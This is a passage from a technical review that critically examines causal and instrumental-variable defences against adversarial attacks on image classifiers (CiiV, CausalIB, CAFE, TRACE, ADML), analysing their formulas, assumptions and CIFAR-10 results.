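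The last row of the table fits least well with the idea of the mask as an instrument. Tang and colleagues tried two simpler formulas for the score g to test whether its exact shape matters. One of them, g(d) = 5/√d, keeps every pixel within about 31 pixels of the centre of gaze under the rule g + u > 0.9. In a 32 × 32 image with the gaze in the middle, the farthest corner is less than 23 pixels away, so the mask hides nothing. With the gaze near a corner, it can hide only a few pixels at the opposite end. Accuracy was nearly unchanged, which Tang and colleagues take as evidence that CiiV is not sensitive to the details of the sampling. If the code follows the printed formulas, the result is better evidence that the method hardly needs the masks on CIFAR-10. The instrument would then have been almost constant, and an instrument that doesn't vary cannot identify anything. The random exposure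 must have supplied nearly all of the variation in the input, and with it most of the robustness.

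## CausalIB: noise in the features as the instrument

Hua and colleagues proposed CausalIB in 2022. It uses random noise as its instrument and adds the noise to the network's internal features instead of the image. They think an instrument makes more sense there because a network bases its decisions on the features it has learned. Tang and colleagues had rejected additive noise for CiiV. They expected its effect on an image to be as hard to interpret as an adversarial perturbation, and they worried that subtracting the outputs for two noisy versions would give training conflicting gradients. CausalIB still uses additive noise and subtracts outputs. It builds on the variational information bottleneck, a kind of network that already has noise in its features.

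### The information bottleneck

Mutual information, written I(A;B), measures in bits how much knowing A reveals about B. If A and B are independent, it is zero. With ten equally common classes, a feature that always identifies the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about it. An information bottleneck looks for features Z that reveal a lot about the label Y and little else about the image X:

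minimise −I(Z;Y) + α · I(Z;X)

A larger α compresses the image more. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for a deep network and real photographs, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced them with bounds that a network can optimise. For each image, their network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every feature. It then draws the feature at random,

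z = μ + σ · e, with e from a standard normal distribution

and a simple linear layer turns the sampled features into class scores. The first term of the objective becomes the usual cross-entropy loss. The second becomes a penalty for the distance between each feature's distribution and a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one feature, the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

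A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image carries no information and adds no penalty, whereas one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 identifies its image much more precisely and adds a penalty of about 3.8. Because precision increases the penalty, the network should make features precise only where that helps to predict the label. Alemi and colleagues reported that such networks were more robust to adversarial examples, and reasoned that a small perturbation does not easily get through features that are already noisy.

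But a bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the label, including spurious patterns. In Hua and colleagues' example, a network that sees many dogs on grass will learn the grass as well as the dog. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024), which proposes a different method with a similar name, demonstrates the problem on a small artificial dataset. An ordinary bottleneck gave different codes to two inputs that had the same causal effect on the outcome, because a confounder made them predict it differently.

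### Turning the noise into an instrument

Hua and colleagues divide the information in an image into content, which they assume is robust, and style, which they assume is not. Style includes backgrounds, colours and camera angles. In their causal graph, style S affects both the data X and the prediction Y, so it is a confounder. The sampling noise R affects X, is independent of S and affects Y only through X, which would make it a valid instrument.

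Their linear model, with the constants left out, is

x = a · s + r

y = w · x + v · s

where s is the style, r the noise, w the effect they want and v the direct effect of style on the prediction. Let y₀ be the output without noise and yᵢ the output with noise rᵢ. Since the image is the same, s does not change, and subtracting gives yᵢ − y₀ = w · rᵢ. Each draw of the noise therefore yields a slope,

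wᵢ = (yᵢ − y₀) / rᵢ

This is the instrumental ratio from Card's study of schooling, because in this model the noise changes x by exactly rᵢ. CausalIB thus comes closer to the textbook method than CiiV, which never computes the ratio. It does not use the slope as an estimate of anything, however. It computes one for each of several draws and penalises the differences between them:

L_causal = Σ | wᵢ − wⱼ | over all pairs of draws

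The complete training loss is the bottleneck loss plus β times this term.

### What equal slopes mean

Suppose a network has a single feature z and outputs 3z. At z = 2 the output is 6. Adding noise of +0.5 to z raises the output to 7.5, a slope of 1.5/0.5 = 3. Adding noise of −1 instead lowers the output to 3, a slope of −3/−1 = 3. Because the slopes are equal, the causal loss is zero, whether z measures the shape of the dog's ears or how green the background is.

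If the output is instead z², it equals 4 at z = 2. The same draws give outputs of 6.25 and 1, with slopes of 4.5 and 3, so the loss is 1.5 even if z measures only the dog. For any smooth function and small draws, the difference between two slopes is roughly half the curvature multiplied by the difference between the draws. The loss therefore favours local linearity, meaning that the output changes in proportion to small changes in the features.

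The linear model leads to the same conclusion. The style term v · s cancels in the subtraction, so the loss is zero for every value of v. CiiV's loss, by contrast, depended on the confounding term in its own linear model. Hua and colleagues say one shortcoming is that a linear causal model cannot reflect highly non-linear networks, but in one dimension their loss has an effect only because networks are non-linear.

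The causal graph also fits the network badly. It includes a direct path from style to prediction, but in a bottleneck network the class scores depend only on the sampled features. Style can influence the prediction only as part of those features, and adding noise to them measures the combined effect of everything they encode, including style.

With many features, r is a vector, so the formula for the slope has to be interpreted. If it divides by the length of r, even a linear network can have unequal slopes. With weights of 3 and 1 on two features, noise of length 1 gives a slope of 3 along one feature and 1 along the other, and a loss of 2. The network can reduce this loss by shrinking all its weights, which makes it less sensitive to noise in any direction. That may well help against attacks, but the loss would be the same if the content and style features were swapped.

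Nothing in the loss distinguishes robust from non-robust features, but Hua and colleagues conclude that the method "can separate robust features and non-robust features". *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) repeats this description.

There is a better explanation for why the term might help. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight line near an image x:

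γ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |

They then showed that no perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than

| δ · ∇ℓ(x) | + γ

A network is therefore robust if its loss is both nearly linear and not steep. Under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, a defence that penalised both terms reached 52.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training on the same architecture. They also argue that, under certain approximations, a small γ is enough because it limits the gradient term too. But they search for the worst perturbation of the image, whereas CausalIB draws random noise in the last layer. A network can be perfectly linear from that layer onwards and still have features that change greatly when an attacker edits a few pixels.

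### Experiments

Hua and colleagues mostly used small networks. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they trained a three-layer perceptron, a simple network without convolutions. For CIFAR-10 they used AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and for CIFAR-100 the more modern ResNet-34. The CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 were:

| Defence (AlexNet) | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack l∞ |
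|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.06% | 30.48% | 0.12% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 90.40% | 44.22% | 22.23% | – |
| Variational bottleneck | 91.93% | 41.89% | 22.81% | 18.60% |
| CiiV | 89.50% | 52.95% | 33.62% | 26.33% |
| CausalIB | 91.76% | 54.11% | 35.89% | 28.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 85.39% | 65.91% | 61.20% | – |

The causal term raises the plain bottleneck's accuracy under AutoAttack by ten points, and CausalIB beats CiiV by about two points. With WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, the lead over CiiV under AutoAttack shrinks to half a point (34.66% against 34.20%), and CiiV is slightly ahead under PGD. On CIFAR-100, CausalIB scores 20.12% under AutoAttack and CiiV scores 18.34%.

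Adversarial training is far more accurate under PGD, but about six points less accurate on clean images. Its 61.20% under PGD is surprisingly high, since the much larger network in the 2017 study by Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at the same perturbation budget. The PGD attack in these experiments may have been unusually weak, which would inflate every result in the PGD column, and there is no AutoAttack result for adversarial training to check against.

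On MNIST, CausalIB kept 53.71% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 50/255, while adversarial training kept 69.84%. CausalIB scored 95.10% under AutoAttack, but only because that test used a budget of 8/255, less than a sixth as large. An undefended network still scored 56.01% at that smaller budget.

The most informative experiments vary the weights of the two terms on MNIST. The plain bottleneck worked best with α = 0.01, and CausalIB with α = 0.05.

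| Bottleneck weight α | Causal weight β | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.11% | 6.76% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 94.62% | 42.99% | 16.88% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 98.41% | 63.61% | 38.98% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 98.85% | 81.07% | 53.71% |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 92.69% | 68.32% | 20.49% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.70% | 66.06% | 41.84% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 95.62% | 74.86% | 29.65% |

The causal term alone achieves much less than the bottleneck alone. One reason may be that the network controls the strength of its own instrument, whereas the young men in Card's study could not change where the colleges were. Alemi and colleagues observed that without the compression penalty, training drives σ towards zero, which removes the noise.

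A small causal term raises accuracy under PGD by about 15 points when α = 0.05 but lowers it by 12 points when α = 0.01. The three other values of β that Hua and colleagues tried at α = 0.01 also did worse than the plain bottleneck. If the term removed the influence of style, it should help at both levels of compression. It is more naturally read as a regulariser that happens to work well with some combinations of α and β and badly with others. Hua and colleagues name the trial-and-error choice of α and β as a shortcoming. They also concede that CausalIB has lower clean accuracy than the plain bottleneck on harder datasets (52.58% against 56.48% on CIFAR-100) and falls well short of adversarial training.

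### The second test of CiiV

These experiments are also an independent test of CiiV. CiiV clearly beat the undefended network, randomised smoothing and the plain bottleneck, so the evidence for its robustness to these attacks no longer comes only from its inventors. However, under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 it scored almost 17 percentage points below the 43.23% that Tang and colleagues had reported.

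The older architecture explains only part of the gap. CiiV still reached only 33.14% on ResNet-34, which is deeper than the ResNet-18 in the original paper. The training also differed, since Hua and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and Tang and colleagues for 110, with a different optimiser.

CiiV lowered clean accuracy from 94.42% to 86.89% in the original experiments but raised it slightly, from 88.06% to 89.50%, in the new ones. Its random exposure step increases robustness but reduces clean accuracy, so Hua and colleagues may have used weaker noise. Weaker noise can't fully explain the difference, because CiiV's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower in the new experiments than in the original paper. Hua and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. The new figures are therefore good evidence that the original score depends heavily on the details of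 training, but only weak evidence that it was wrong.

### Gradient masking in bottleneck networks

A more serious doubt concerns the bottleneck itself. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) found in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* that much of the robustness reported for such networks was gradient masking. Their co-author Alexander Alemi had co-invented the variational bottleneck.

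On MNIST they trained a three-layer perceptron with a bottleneck weight of 0.01 and attacked it using PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.2, or 51/255. PGD starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart it from other points and keep the best result. The network's accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. Hua and colleagues measured 41.84% for the plain bottleneck in almost the same set-up, so their figure probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the network.

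On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues tested a refined version called the conditional entropy bottleneck. Under PGD with a single start, even some of their undefended networks were more accurate than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy fell to zero for the undefended networks and to 15.8% for the best bottleneck network. Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The loss around a test image was often so flat that its gradient gave the attack little useful information.

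They also built a small problem with two features. The first ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the correct label. The second, fragile feature ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign is right 90% of the time. Perfect compression would keep only the sign of the first feature, which is one bit. The trained bottleneck used both features, so an attacker could fool it by shifting the fragile one by 1. CausalIB's loss would not obviously correct this, because a network can respond linearly to a fragile feature.

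Hua and colleagues cite these findings as a motivation. They argue that CausalIB avoids gradient masking because it passes several standard checks. For example, FGSM does less damage than PGD, and very large perturbations reduce accuracy to chance. Black-box attacks, which cannot use the network's own gradients, should also do less damage than attacks that can. CausalIB passes this check for PGD by only 0.13 points, with 36.02% accuracy under the black-box attack and 35.89% under the attack with full access, a difference well within the variation between runs. The plain bottleneck fails the same check for FGSM, with 39.40% accuracy under the black-box attack and 41.89% under the attack with full access.

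They also report an "adaptive" test with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which left CausalIB with 35.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This standard attack was not designed around the random features. They report no attack that averages over the noise, and they don't report PGD with many restarts, the test that had broken the plain bottleneck. AutoAttack might have exposed the same weakness on MNIST at a budget of 50/255, but not at 8/255.

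The causal term could in principle reduce the masking, because the gradient points an attack in the right direction when the loss is linear around an image. Korshunova and colleagues had suggested combining bottlenecks with a penalty on curvature or with adversarial training. CausalIB resembles the curvature penalty, but only in the last layer. In *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense*, Yan, Hua and colleagues (2025) report that CausalIB improves robustness both with and without adversarial training, and they extend the method to Tiny ImageNet and to vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) also combine a bottleneck with an already robust network, which they use as a teacher for the network they train.

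## CAFE: the change an attack makes to the features as the instrument

CAFE (short for "causal features") uses the change an attack makes to a network's internal features as its instrument, whereas CiiV and CausalIB draw theirs from a random number generator. Kim and colleagues presented it in June 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They take an adversarially trained network, attack its input images, and use the resulting change in features to try to estimate the features that would still lead to the correct label despite the attack. They then train a new network to make its predictions under attack resemble the predictions from those estimated features. CAFE is therefore an addition to adversarial training, while CiiV and CausalIB can work without it.

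### The variables

The method treats a network as two parts that meet after the last convolutional layer. The front turns an image into features, which are long lists of numbers, and the head turns the features into class probabilities. For a clean image x and its adversarial version x + δ, write

N = features of x

T = features of x + δ

Z = T − N

The attacked features T are the treatment, and the change Z in the features is the instrument. The outcome Y is the "causal features", from which the head would predict the correct label regardless of the attack. The confounders are the suspected sources of vulnerability, such as non-robust features. Kim and colleagues consider Z a reasonable instrument because a change in features should be of little use to the head without the natural features N.

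### The moment condition

Card's ratio of two differences works for a single treatment with a linear effect. CAFE needs a version for thousands of features and an unknown function h from treatment to outcome. That version is the moment condition:

E[ Y − h(T) | Z ] = 0

The difference Y − h(T) is h's error. The condition requires this error to average zero among all cases with the same value of the instrument.

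The earlier example with two coin tosses shows why this picks out the causal effect. With the true effect, h(X) = 2X, the errors are 3 and −3 whether the instrument R is +1 or −1, so they average zero for each value of R. With the biased slope of 3.5, the errors depend on the instrument, averaging −1.5 where R = +1 and 1.5 where R = −1.

The traditional way to use this condition is two-stage least squares, which predicts the treatment from the instrument and then regresses the outcome on the prediction. It assumes a linear h, and Kim and colleagues cite work showing that non-linear versions give biased estimates when the treatment has many dimensions. They use the generalised method of moments instead, which multiplies the error by a test function g of the instrument and requires the average product to be zero:

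E[ (Y − h(T)) · g(Z) ] = 0 for every g

In the coin example, the test function g(R) = −R gives an average of 1.5 for the slope of 3.5. Every test function gives an average of zero for the true slope, so the 1.5 shows that the slope of 3.5 is biased.

Nobody can check infinitely many test functions, so recent methods train one neural network as h and another as g:

minimise over h the maximum over g of E[ (Y − h(T)) · g(Z) ]

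Training adjusts g to find the largest violation of the condition and h to remove it. Microsoft Research's *Adversarial machine learning and instrumental variables for flexible causal modeling* describes this approach as a blend of instrumental-variable estimation and generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks trained against each other. "Adversarial" here refers to training h and g against each other. The method was meant for ordinary observational data and is unrelated to adversarial examples.

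### How CAFE changes the game

In CAFE, g both weights the errors and produces the treatment, whereas in the textbook game the data supply the treatment. It takes the attack's change Z and returns a more harmful change g(Z), which Kim and colleagues call a worst-case counterfactual. The hypothesis model h then turns g(Z) into a corrected change, and adding this to N gives the estimate of the causal features, N + h(g(Z)). Both h and g modify only the change, not N, because features generated from scratch might not correspond to any possible image.

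Kim and colleagues note that each Z now leads to exactly one treatment, g(Z), so they drop the average over treatments from the moment condition. But the instrument was useful because of this average. In the coin example, cases with the same R had different values of the confounder C and the treatment X, and the influence of C cancelled between them. This cancellation can't happen if the instrument fixes the treatment completely. Either Z is unrelated to the confounders, in which case g(Z) is too and ordinary regression would give the right answer, or Z is related to them and the instrument is invalid. In the extreme case, the treatment serves as its own instrument. With X in place of R, the instrumental ratio in the coin example is cov(X, Y)/cov(X, X) = 7/2 = 3.5, the same biased slope as before.

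The outcome Y is also a difficulty, because nobody has ever observed a "causal feature", so there is nothing to compare h with. Kim and colleagues use the image's label instead. They pass each set of features through the head and take the logarithms of the class probabilities. The label assigns probability 1 to the correct class, so the target logarithm for that class is 0. For every other class it is minus infinity, and the implementation ignores those entries.

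Let p_h be the probability that the head gives to the correct class from N + h(g(Z)), and p_g the probability it gives from N + g(Z). The error becomes 0 − log p_h, and the formula multiplies it by log p_g. This product is never positive, so minimising it exactly as printed would train h to make the correct class less likely. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues assume that the moment is never negative, so they presumably intend

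minimise over h the maximum over g of the average of (−log p_h) · (−log p_g)

This is the product of two cross-entropy losses. If g has reduced the probability of the correct class to 0.1 and h restores it to 0.8, the product is 2.30 × 0.22 = 0.51. If h restores it to 0.95, the product falls to 0.12.

The result is a network h trained with the correct label to repair damaged features. The objective contains no term for a confounder and doesn't distinguish a dog's ears from the grass behind it. If grass features raise the head's score for "dog", h can restore the right answer by strengthening them.

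Without a restraint, g could also win by producing features far outside anything the network computes from real images. The final objective therefore subtracts a penalty from g's score:

| E[ Z − g(Z) ] |²

This keeps the average output of g close to the average change that real attacks make. As printed, the term compares only averages, so g could raise a feature by 5 for one image and lower it by 5 for another without penalty. Kim and colleagues derive the term from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of functions can fit random noise. On two datasets, the penalty narrowed the gap between the ideal moments and those measured from samples. It also made the classes predicted from h's features more evenly distributed, which suggests that without it h had learned to repair only a limited range of features.

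### What the repaired features show

Kim and colleagues passed several combinations of features through the head, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy from N + g(Z) was lower than from the attacked features. Accuracy from N + h(Z) was much higher and stayed high under FGSM, PGD and a form of the Carlini–Wagner attack. They used this accuracy in place of an average treatment effect, the usual summary of a causal estimate.

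The high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because h only needs to undo the attack. An h that returned zero for every input would leave the natural features N and so give the network's clean accuracy, which was 82.0% for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.5% under PGD. A repair network trained on the correct labels should do well whether or not it has found a cause.

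They also generated pictures to visualise each set of features. The features from h looked like the object in the photograph, while those from g had shifted towards something else. In one example, a photograph of a fence turned into a hen, with red flowers becoming its comb. In another, people beside a croquet ball came to look like a langur, a kind of monkey. The contrast confirms that h and g learned what their training objective rewards, but the features from h include N, which already described the object.

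### From repaired features to a training penalty

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that h cannot defend a classifier in use. Computing Z requires the features of both the attacked image and the clean one, but a deployed classifier receives a single image, with no indication of whether it has been altered.

They therefore use h only during training, through a step called causal inversion. It looks for a small perturbation η of the clean image that makes the network's prediction match the prediction from the repaired features:

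minimise KL( head(N + h(Z)) ‖ f(x + η) ) over all η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the whole network and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Inversion is useful because there may be no image that produces exactly the features h outputs. The search yields a real image, x + η, within the usual perturbation budget, and the front of the network can compute its features normally.

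The training loss is then

L = L_defence + KL( f(x + η) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where L_defence is the loss of whichever form of adversarial training CAFE is added to. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the helpful image and 0.4 on the attacked one, with two classes in all, the added term is 0.55. It falls to 0.12 if the probability under attack rises to 0.7.

By this stage the instrument no longer appears in the penalty, which compares predictions for two perturbed copies of an image, one perturbed to help the classifier and one to harm it. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had proposed a loss of the same form, without any causal theory, in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022). They create an "inverse adversarial example" by changing an image slightly to make the network more confident in the correct class. They then penalise the KL divergence between the network's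 predictions for this example and for the attacked image. To save time, they use one such perturbation for all images of a class.

They wanted to fix a problem with many forms of adversarial training, which pull the prediction for an attacked image towards the prediction for the clean one. This does harm when the network also misclassifies the clean image. An inverse adversarial example is more likely to supply a correct target. CAFE could help for the same reason, since h is trained to make the correct class likely. Showing that the instrumental-variable step contributes something would require comparing h's targets with inverse adversarial examples on the same network, with everything else unchanged.

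A confident target does not necessarily depend on the object in the picture either. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared networks' attention maps on ImageNet photographs with the true outlines of object and background. Perturbations towards the correct class shifted attention from the object to the background. Stronger perturbations increased the overlap with the background more in a network trained by Dong and colleagues' method than in one with standard adversarial training. CAFE chooses its helpful perturbations differently, so this result may not apply to it. Still, making the water bluer can make a network more certain that a picture shows a sea turtle, and neither h nor the inversion step penalises this change.

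### Accuracy under AutoAttack

CAFE's experimental results are more reliable than its theory. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with no random components, so AutoAttack can use its gradients directly, which avoids the main difficulty in testing CiiV and CausalIB.

Kim and colleagues added CAFE to five kinds of adversarial training. Besides the standard kind, they used TRADES and MART, which already penalise differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, and AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. HELP tries to avoid leaving an excessive margin between the training images and the boundary where the prediction changes. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255, were:

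| Adversarial training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with CAFE | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNet-34-10 with CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.0% | 46.2% | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| TRADES | 46.1% | 46.7% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| MART | 45.5% | 46.2% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| AWP | 46.9% | 47.8% | 50.1% | 51.1% |
| HELP | 47.4% | 48.5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with VGG-16 and on two more datasets, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. CAFE raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all 45 combinations of dataset, network and baseline, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points. Chance variation between training runs could explain any one of the smaller gains, but it is very unlikely to explain a gain in every combination.

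On CIFAR-10, however, CAFE adds three to four points to standard adversarial training with these two networks and only about one point to the stronger methods. Standard adversarial training with CAFE nearly matches plain TRADES (46.2% against 46.1% on ResNet-18, and 49.5% against 49.0% on WideResNet-34-10). This would make sense if much of CAFE's benefit came simply from having a consistency penalty, which TRADES and MART already have. The remaining point or so may come from better targets, and the comparison with inverse adversarial examples would show whether those targets need an instrument.

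CAFE's gains are also smaller under AutoAttack than under weaker attacks, so they look larger in studies that use no attack stronger than PGD. Against 30-step PGD, adding CAFE to HELP gained 2.4 points on ResNet-18 and 2.2 points on WideResNet-34-10, about twice the AutoAttack gains in the table.

CAFE's effect on clean accuracy varies with the training method. With standard training, clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 82.6% on ResNet-18 and from 84.3% to 85.7% on WideResNet-34-10, so CAFE improved both clean and robust accuracy. With TRADES, clean accuracy fell by 2.3 and 2.6 points, more than CAFE gained in robust accuracy.

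The baseline was rather weak. *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023) reports 49.5% under AutoAttack for a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18, higher than any ResNet-18 result in the table. The same three researchers wrote both papers and used the same dataset and budget, but the training settings differed.

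### Checking the instrument

CAFE's inventors, unlike those of CiiV and CausalIB, looked for evidence in their data that the instrument is valid. They report three measurements for each network. On CIFAR-10 these were:

| Measurement | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the attacked features T | 44.8% | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Accuracy from the change Z alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
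| Correlation between Z and T | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation establishes relevance, which was never in doubt because T is the sum of N and Z.

Kim and colleagues use the zeros in the middle row to support the exclusion restriction. When they passed Z through the head without the natural features, the head never predicted the correct class, and they concluded that Z has no direct connection with the outcome. But answers unrelated to the labels, such as the same class every time, would be right 10% of the time on average. For accuracy to fall to 0.0%, something in the head's input must steer it away from the correct class.

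Z therefore carries information about the label. An answer that is always wrong rules out one class in ten, which provides log₂(10/9), or about 0.15, of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class. That is only a lower limit, and a network trained to predict labels from Z might extract much more. This is expected because the attacker used the correct label to choose which way to push the features.

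This does not refute the exclusion restriction, which allows the instrument Z to be informative about the outcome. The restriction requires that changing the instrument leave the outcome unchanged when the treatment and the confounders are held fixed. That rules out a second route from the instrument to the outcome, such as better jobs in college towns. If the treatment has an effect, the instrument and the outcome will normally be correlated, as college proximity and pay were in Card's study.

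If Z had given the head no information about the outcome, that would also have been a problem, because Z would have been at best "IV-like", like a random mask that carries no information about the correct label. For such variables, Akbar and colleagues suggest combining the instrumental loss with an ordinary prediction loss.

Holding only the treatment fixed would not test the restriction either. In the coin example, X is 0 in two of the four cases. In those two cases, Y is 3 when R = −1 and −3 when R = +1, although R has no direct effect on Y. The difference comes from C, which must be high when R is low for X to stay the same. A proper test would also have to hold C fixed, but C is unmeasured in most applications.

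Such a test is impossible in CAFE, even in principle. The natural features N are confounders because they influence the attacked features T and also reflect the content that determines the right answer. Since Z = T − N, fixing T and N also fixes Z. The exclusion restriction then holds trivially, and the instrument's validity depends entirely on whether Z is independent of N and the other confounders.

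Independence concerns whether Z varies with hidden causes of the outcome. Kim and colleagues cite the first row of the table as evidence of independence. They argue that adversarial training makes networks robust to changes like Z, so it already works towards satisfying the moment condition, and that the accuracy from T shows it has succeeded to some extent. But robust accuracy measures how often a network is right, and it could be 45% whether or not Z varies with those hidden causes.

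The way attacks work suggests that Z does vary with the confounders. The attacker computes the perturbation from the image, its correct label and the network's weights. If a network recognises sea turtles by the blue water, an attack on a turtle photograph will probably change the features that respond to blue, and an attack on a tortoise in the sand will change them differently. Z then varies with the background, which is the confounder. In Card's study, the equivalent would be a government that built its colleges next to the homes of the most promising pupils. Non-robust features, one of the suspected confounders, are also the ones an attacker has most reason to exploit.

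The correlation that Kim and colleagues report between Z and T also raises the suspicion that Z is correlated with N. If Z were independent of N, the square of its correlation with T would be the share of T's variance that comes from the attack. A correlation of 0.9 would put this share at 81%, so an almost invisible perturbation would account for about four times as much of the variance as the differences between photographs. That is hard to believe of networks trained to resist such perturbations. A correlation between Z and N would explain the figure more easily, although the figure also depends on how Kim and colleagues pooled thousands of features into one number.

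The random point from which PGD starts is independent of everything else. With the image, label and weights held fixed, different starting points would produce different values of Z for reasons unrelated to any confounder. CAFE does not isolate this variation, which could serve as an instrument, though probably a weak one if most starting points lead to similar attacks.

Kim and colleagues also assume homogeneity, by which they mean that robustness stays high for every image whatever its natural features. However, Lee and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks under attack were far more accurate on some CIFAR-10 classes than on others, whatever the architecture or defence. Although they measured ordinary predictions rather than the output of h, their results make a uniform effect less plausible.

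### Reuse in object detection

No one seems to have independently re-tested CAFE on image classifiers. The closest work is *TRACE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which uses CAFE's instrument to defend object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in a scene. *TRACE* defends them against adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker places on or near an object to hide it. As in CAFE, Z is the difference between attacked and clean features, and h and g compete. Causal inversion then turns the result into images for fine-tuning an existing detector.

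They compared TRACE with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on the same patches. Ordinary fine-tuning had used patches rotated by up to 30 degrees, and the resulting detectors often lost confidence at larger angles. Detectors trained with TRACE had steadier confidence across angles, positions and brightness levels. On unattacked images, both methods scored 0.538 out of 1 for detection with YOLOv5. With the newer YOLOv8, TRACE scored 0.580 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.540, while the original detector scored 0.681. These results suggest that training with CAFE-style targets can help against attacks other than the small pixel changes for which Kim and colleagues designed it.

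They give less support to the theory. The TRACE paper argues for all three instrument conditions from the structure of the detector and reports no statistical test. It defends independence by saying that Z arises from the location, brightness and angle of the patch, which are "exogenously determined", meaning set from outside the system. A trainer who drew these properties at random could use them as an instrument. But Z also depends on the pattern of the patch, which an optimiser has tuned against the detector, and on the image underneath. Lee and colleagues also list patch location, rotation and brightness in their conference slides as the confounders that TRACE is supposed to eliminate. If those properties are the confounders, an instrument that arises from them cannot be independent of them.

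## ADML and HICAT: causal corrections to adversarial training

In 2023, Lee and colleagues, the three researchers who developed CAFE, presented a second causal defence, Adversarial Double Machine Learning (ADML), at the computer-vision conference ICCV. ADML does not use an instrument. It takes the attacker's perturbation as the treatment, tries to estimate its effect on the network, and then trains the network to reduce that effect. HICAT, which followed in June 2026, corrects adversarial training for the network's reliance on the background of a picture. Like CAFE, both methods add terms to the usual training loss and produce an ordinary network that AutoAttack can test directly.

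### Double machine learning

Double machine learning estimates the effect of a treatment when the analyst has measured the confounders but doesn't know how they affect the treatment and the outcome. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MTurk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. An economist wants to know how the reward for a job affects the time until someone takes it. The kind of job may influence both, and some information about it is in the written description, which doesn't fit into a simple formula.

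Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, write the problem as two equations:

Y = θ · T + g(C) + U

T = m(C) + V

Y is the outcome (the waiting time), T the treatment (the reward) and C the confounders (the features of the task). U and V are the remaining variation, which C does not predict. The analyst wants θ, the effect of the treatment. The function g describes how the confounders influence the outcome, and m describes how they influence the treatment. Both are needed only to find θ, and a machine-learning model can estimate each.

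A simple approach would estimate g, subtract it from Y and regress the rest on T. But machine-learning models deliberately smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, so the estimate of g is systematically a little wrong, and the error carries over into θ. Double machine learning also estimates m. It then uses only V̂ = T − m̂(C), the part of the treatment that the confounders do not predict:

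θ̂ = Σ V̂ · (Y − ĝ(C)) / Σ V̂ · T

Chernozhukov and colleagues note that this is a form of instrumental-variable estimate, with V̂ as the instrument. Its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller than either. This property is called orthogonality.

In the earlier example with two coin tosses, the treatment was C + R and the outcome was twice the treatment plus 3C. Suppose the analyst can now see C, but the model of g has learned 2.5C instead of 3C. The simple approach then estimates an effect of 2.25 instead of 2. If the model of m has also learned 0.9C instead of C, the double estimate is 2.05. If either model were exactly right, the double estimate would be 2.

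A flexible model also partly memorises its training data, so its errors are related to the observations it learned from. To avoid this second bias, the analyst splits the sample, fits both models on one half and estimates θ on the other. The analyst then swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the two estimates. This is called cross-fitting.

The method removes estimation errors but cannot correct for a missing confounder. It is an elaborate form of back-door adjustment, which Tang and colleagues ruled out for images because the suspect patterns are too subtle to list. Ahrens and colleagues stress that the method is useful only once the analyst has defined the effect and understands the assumptions that link it to the data.

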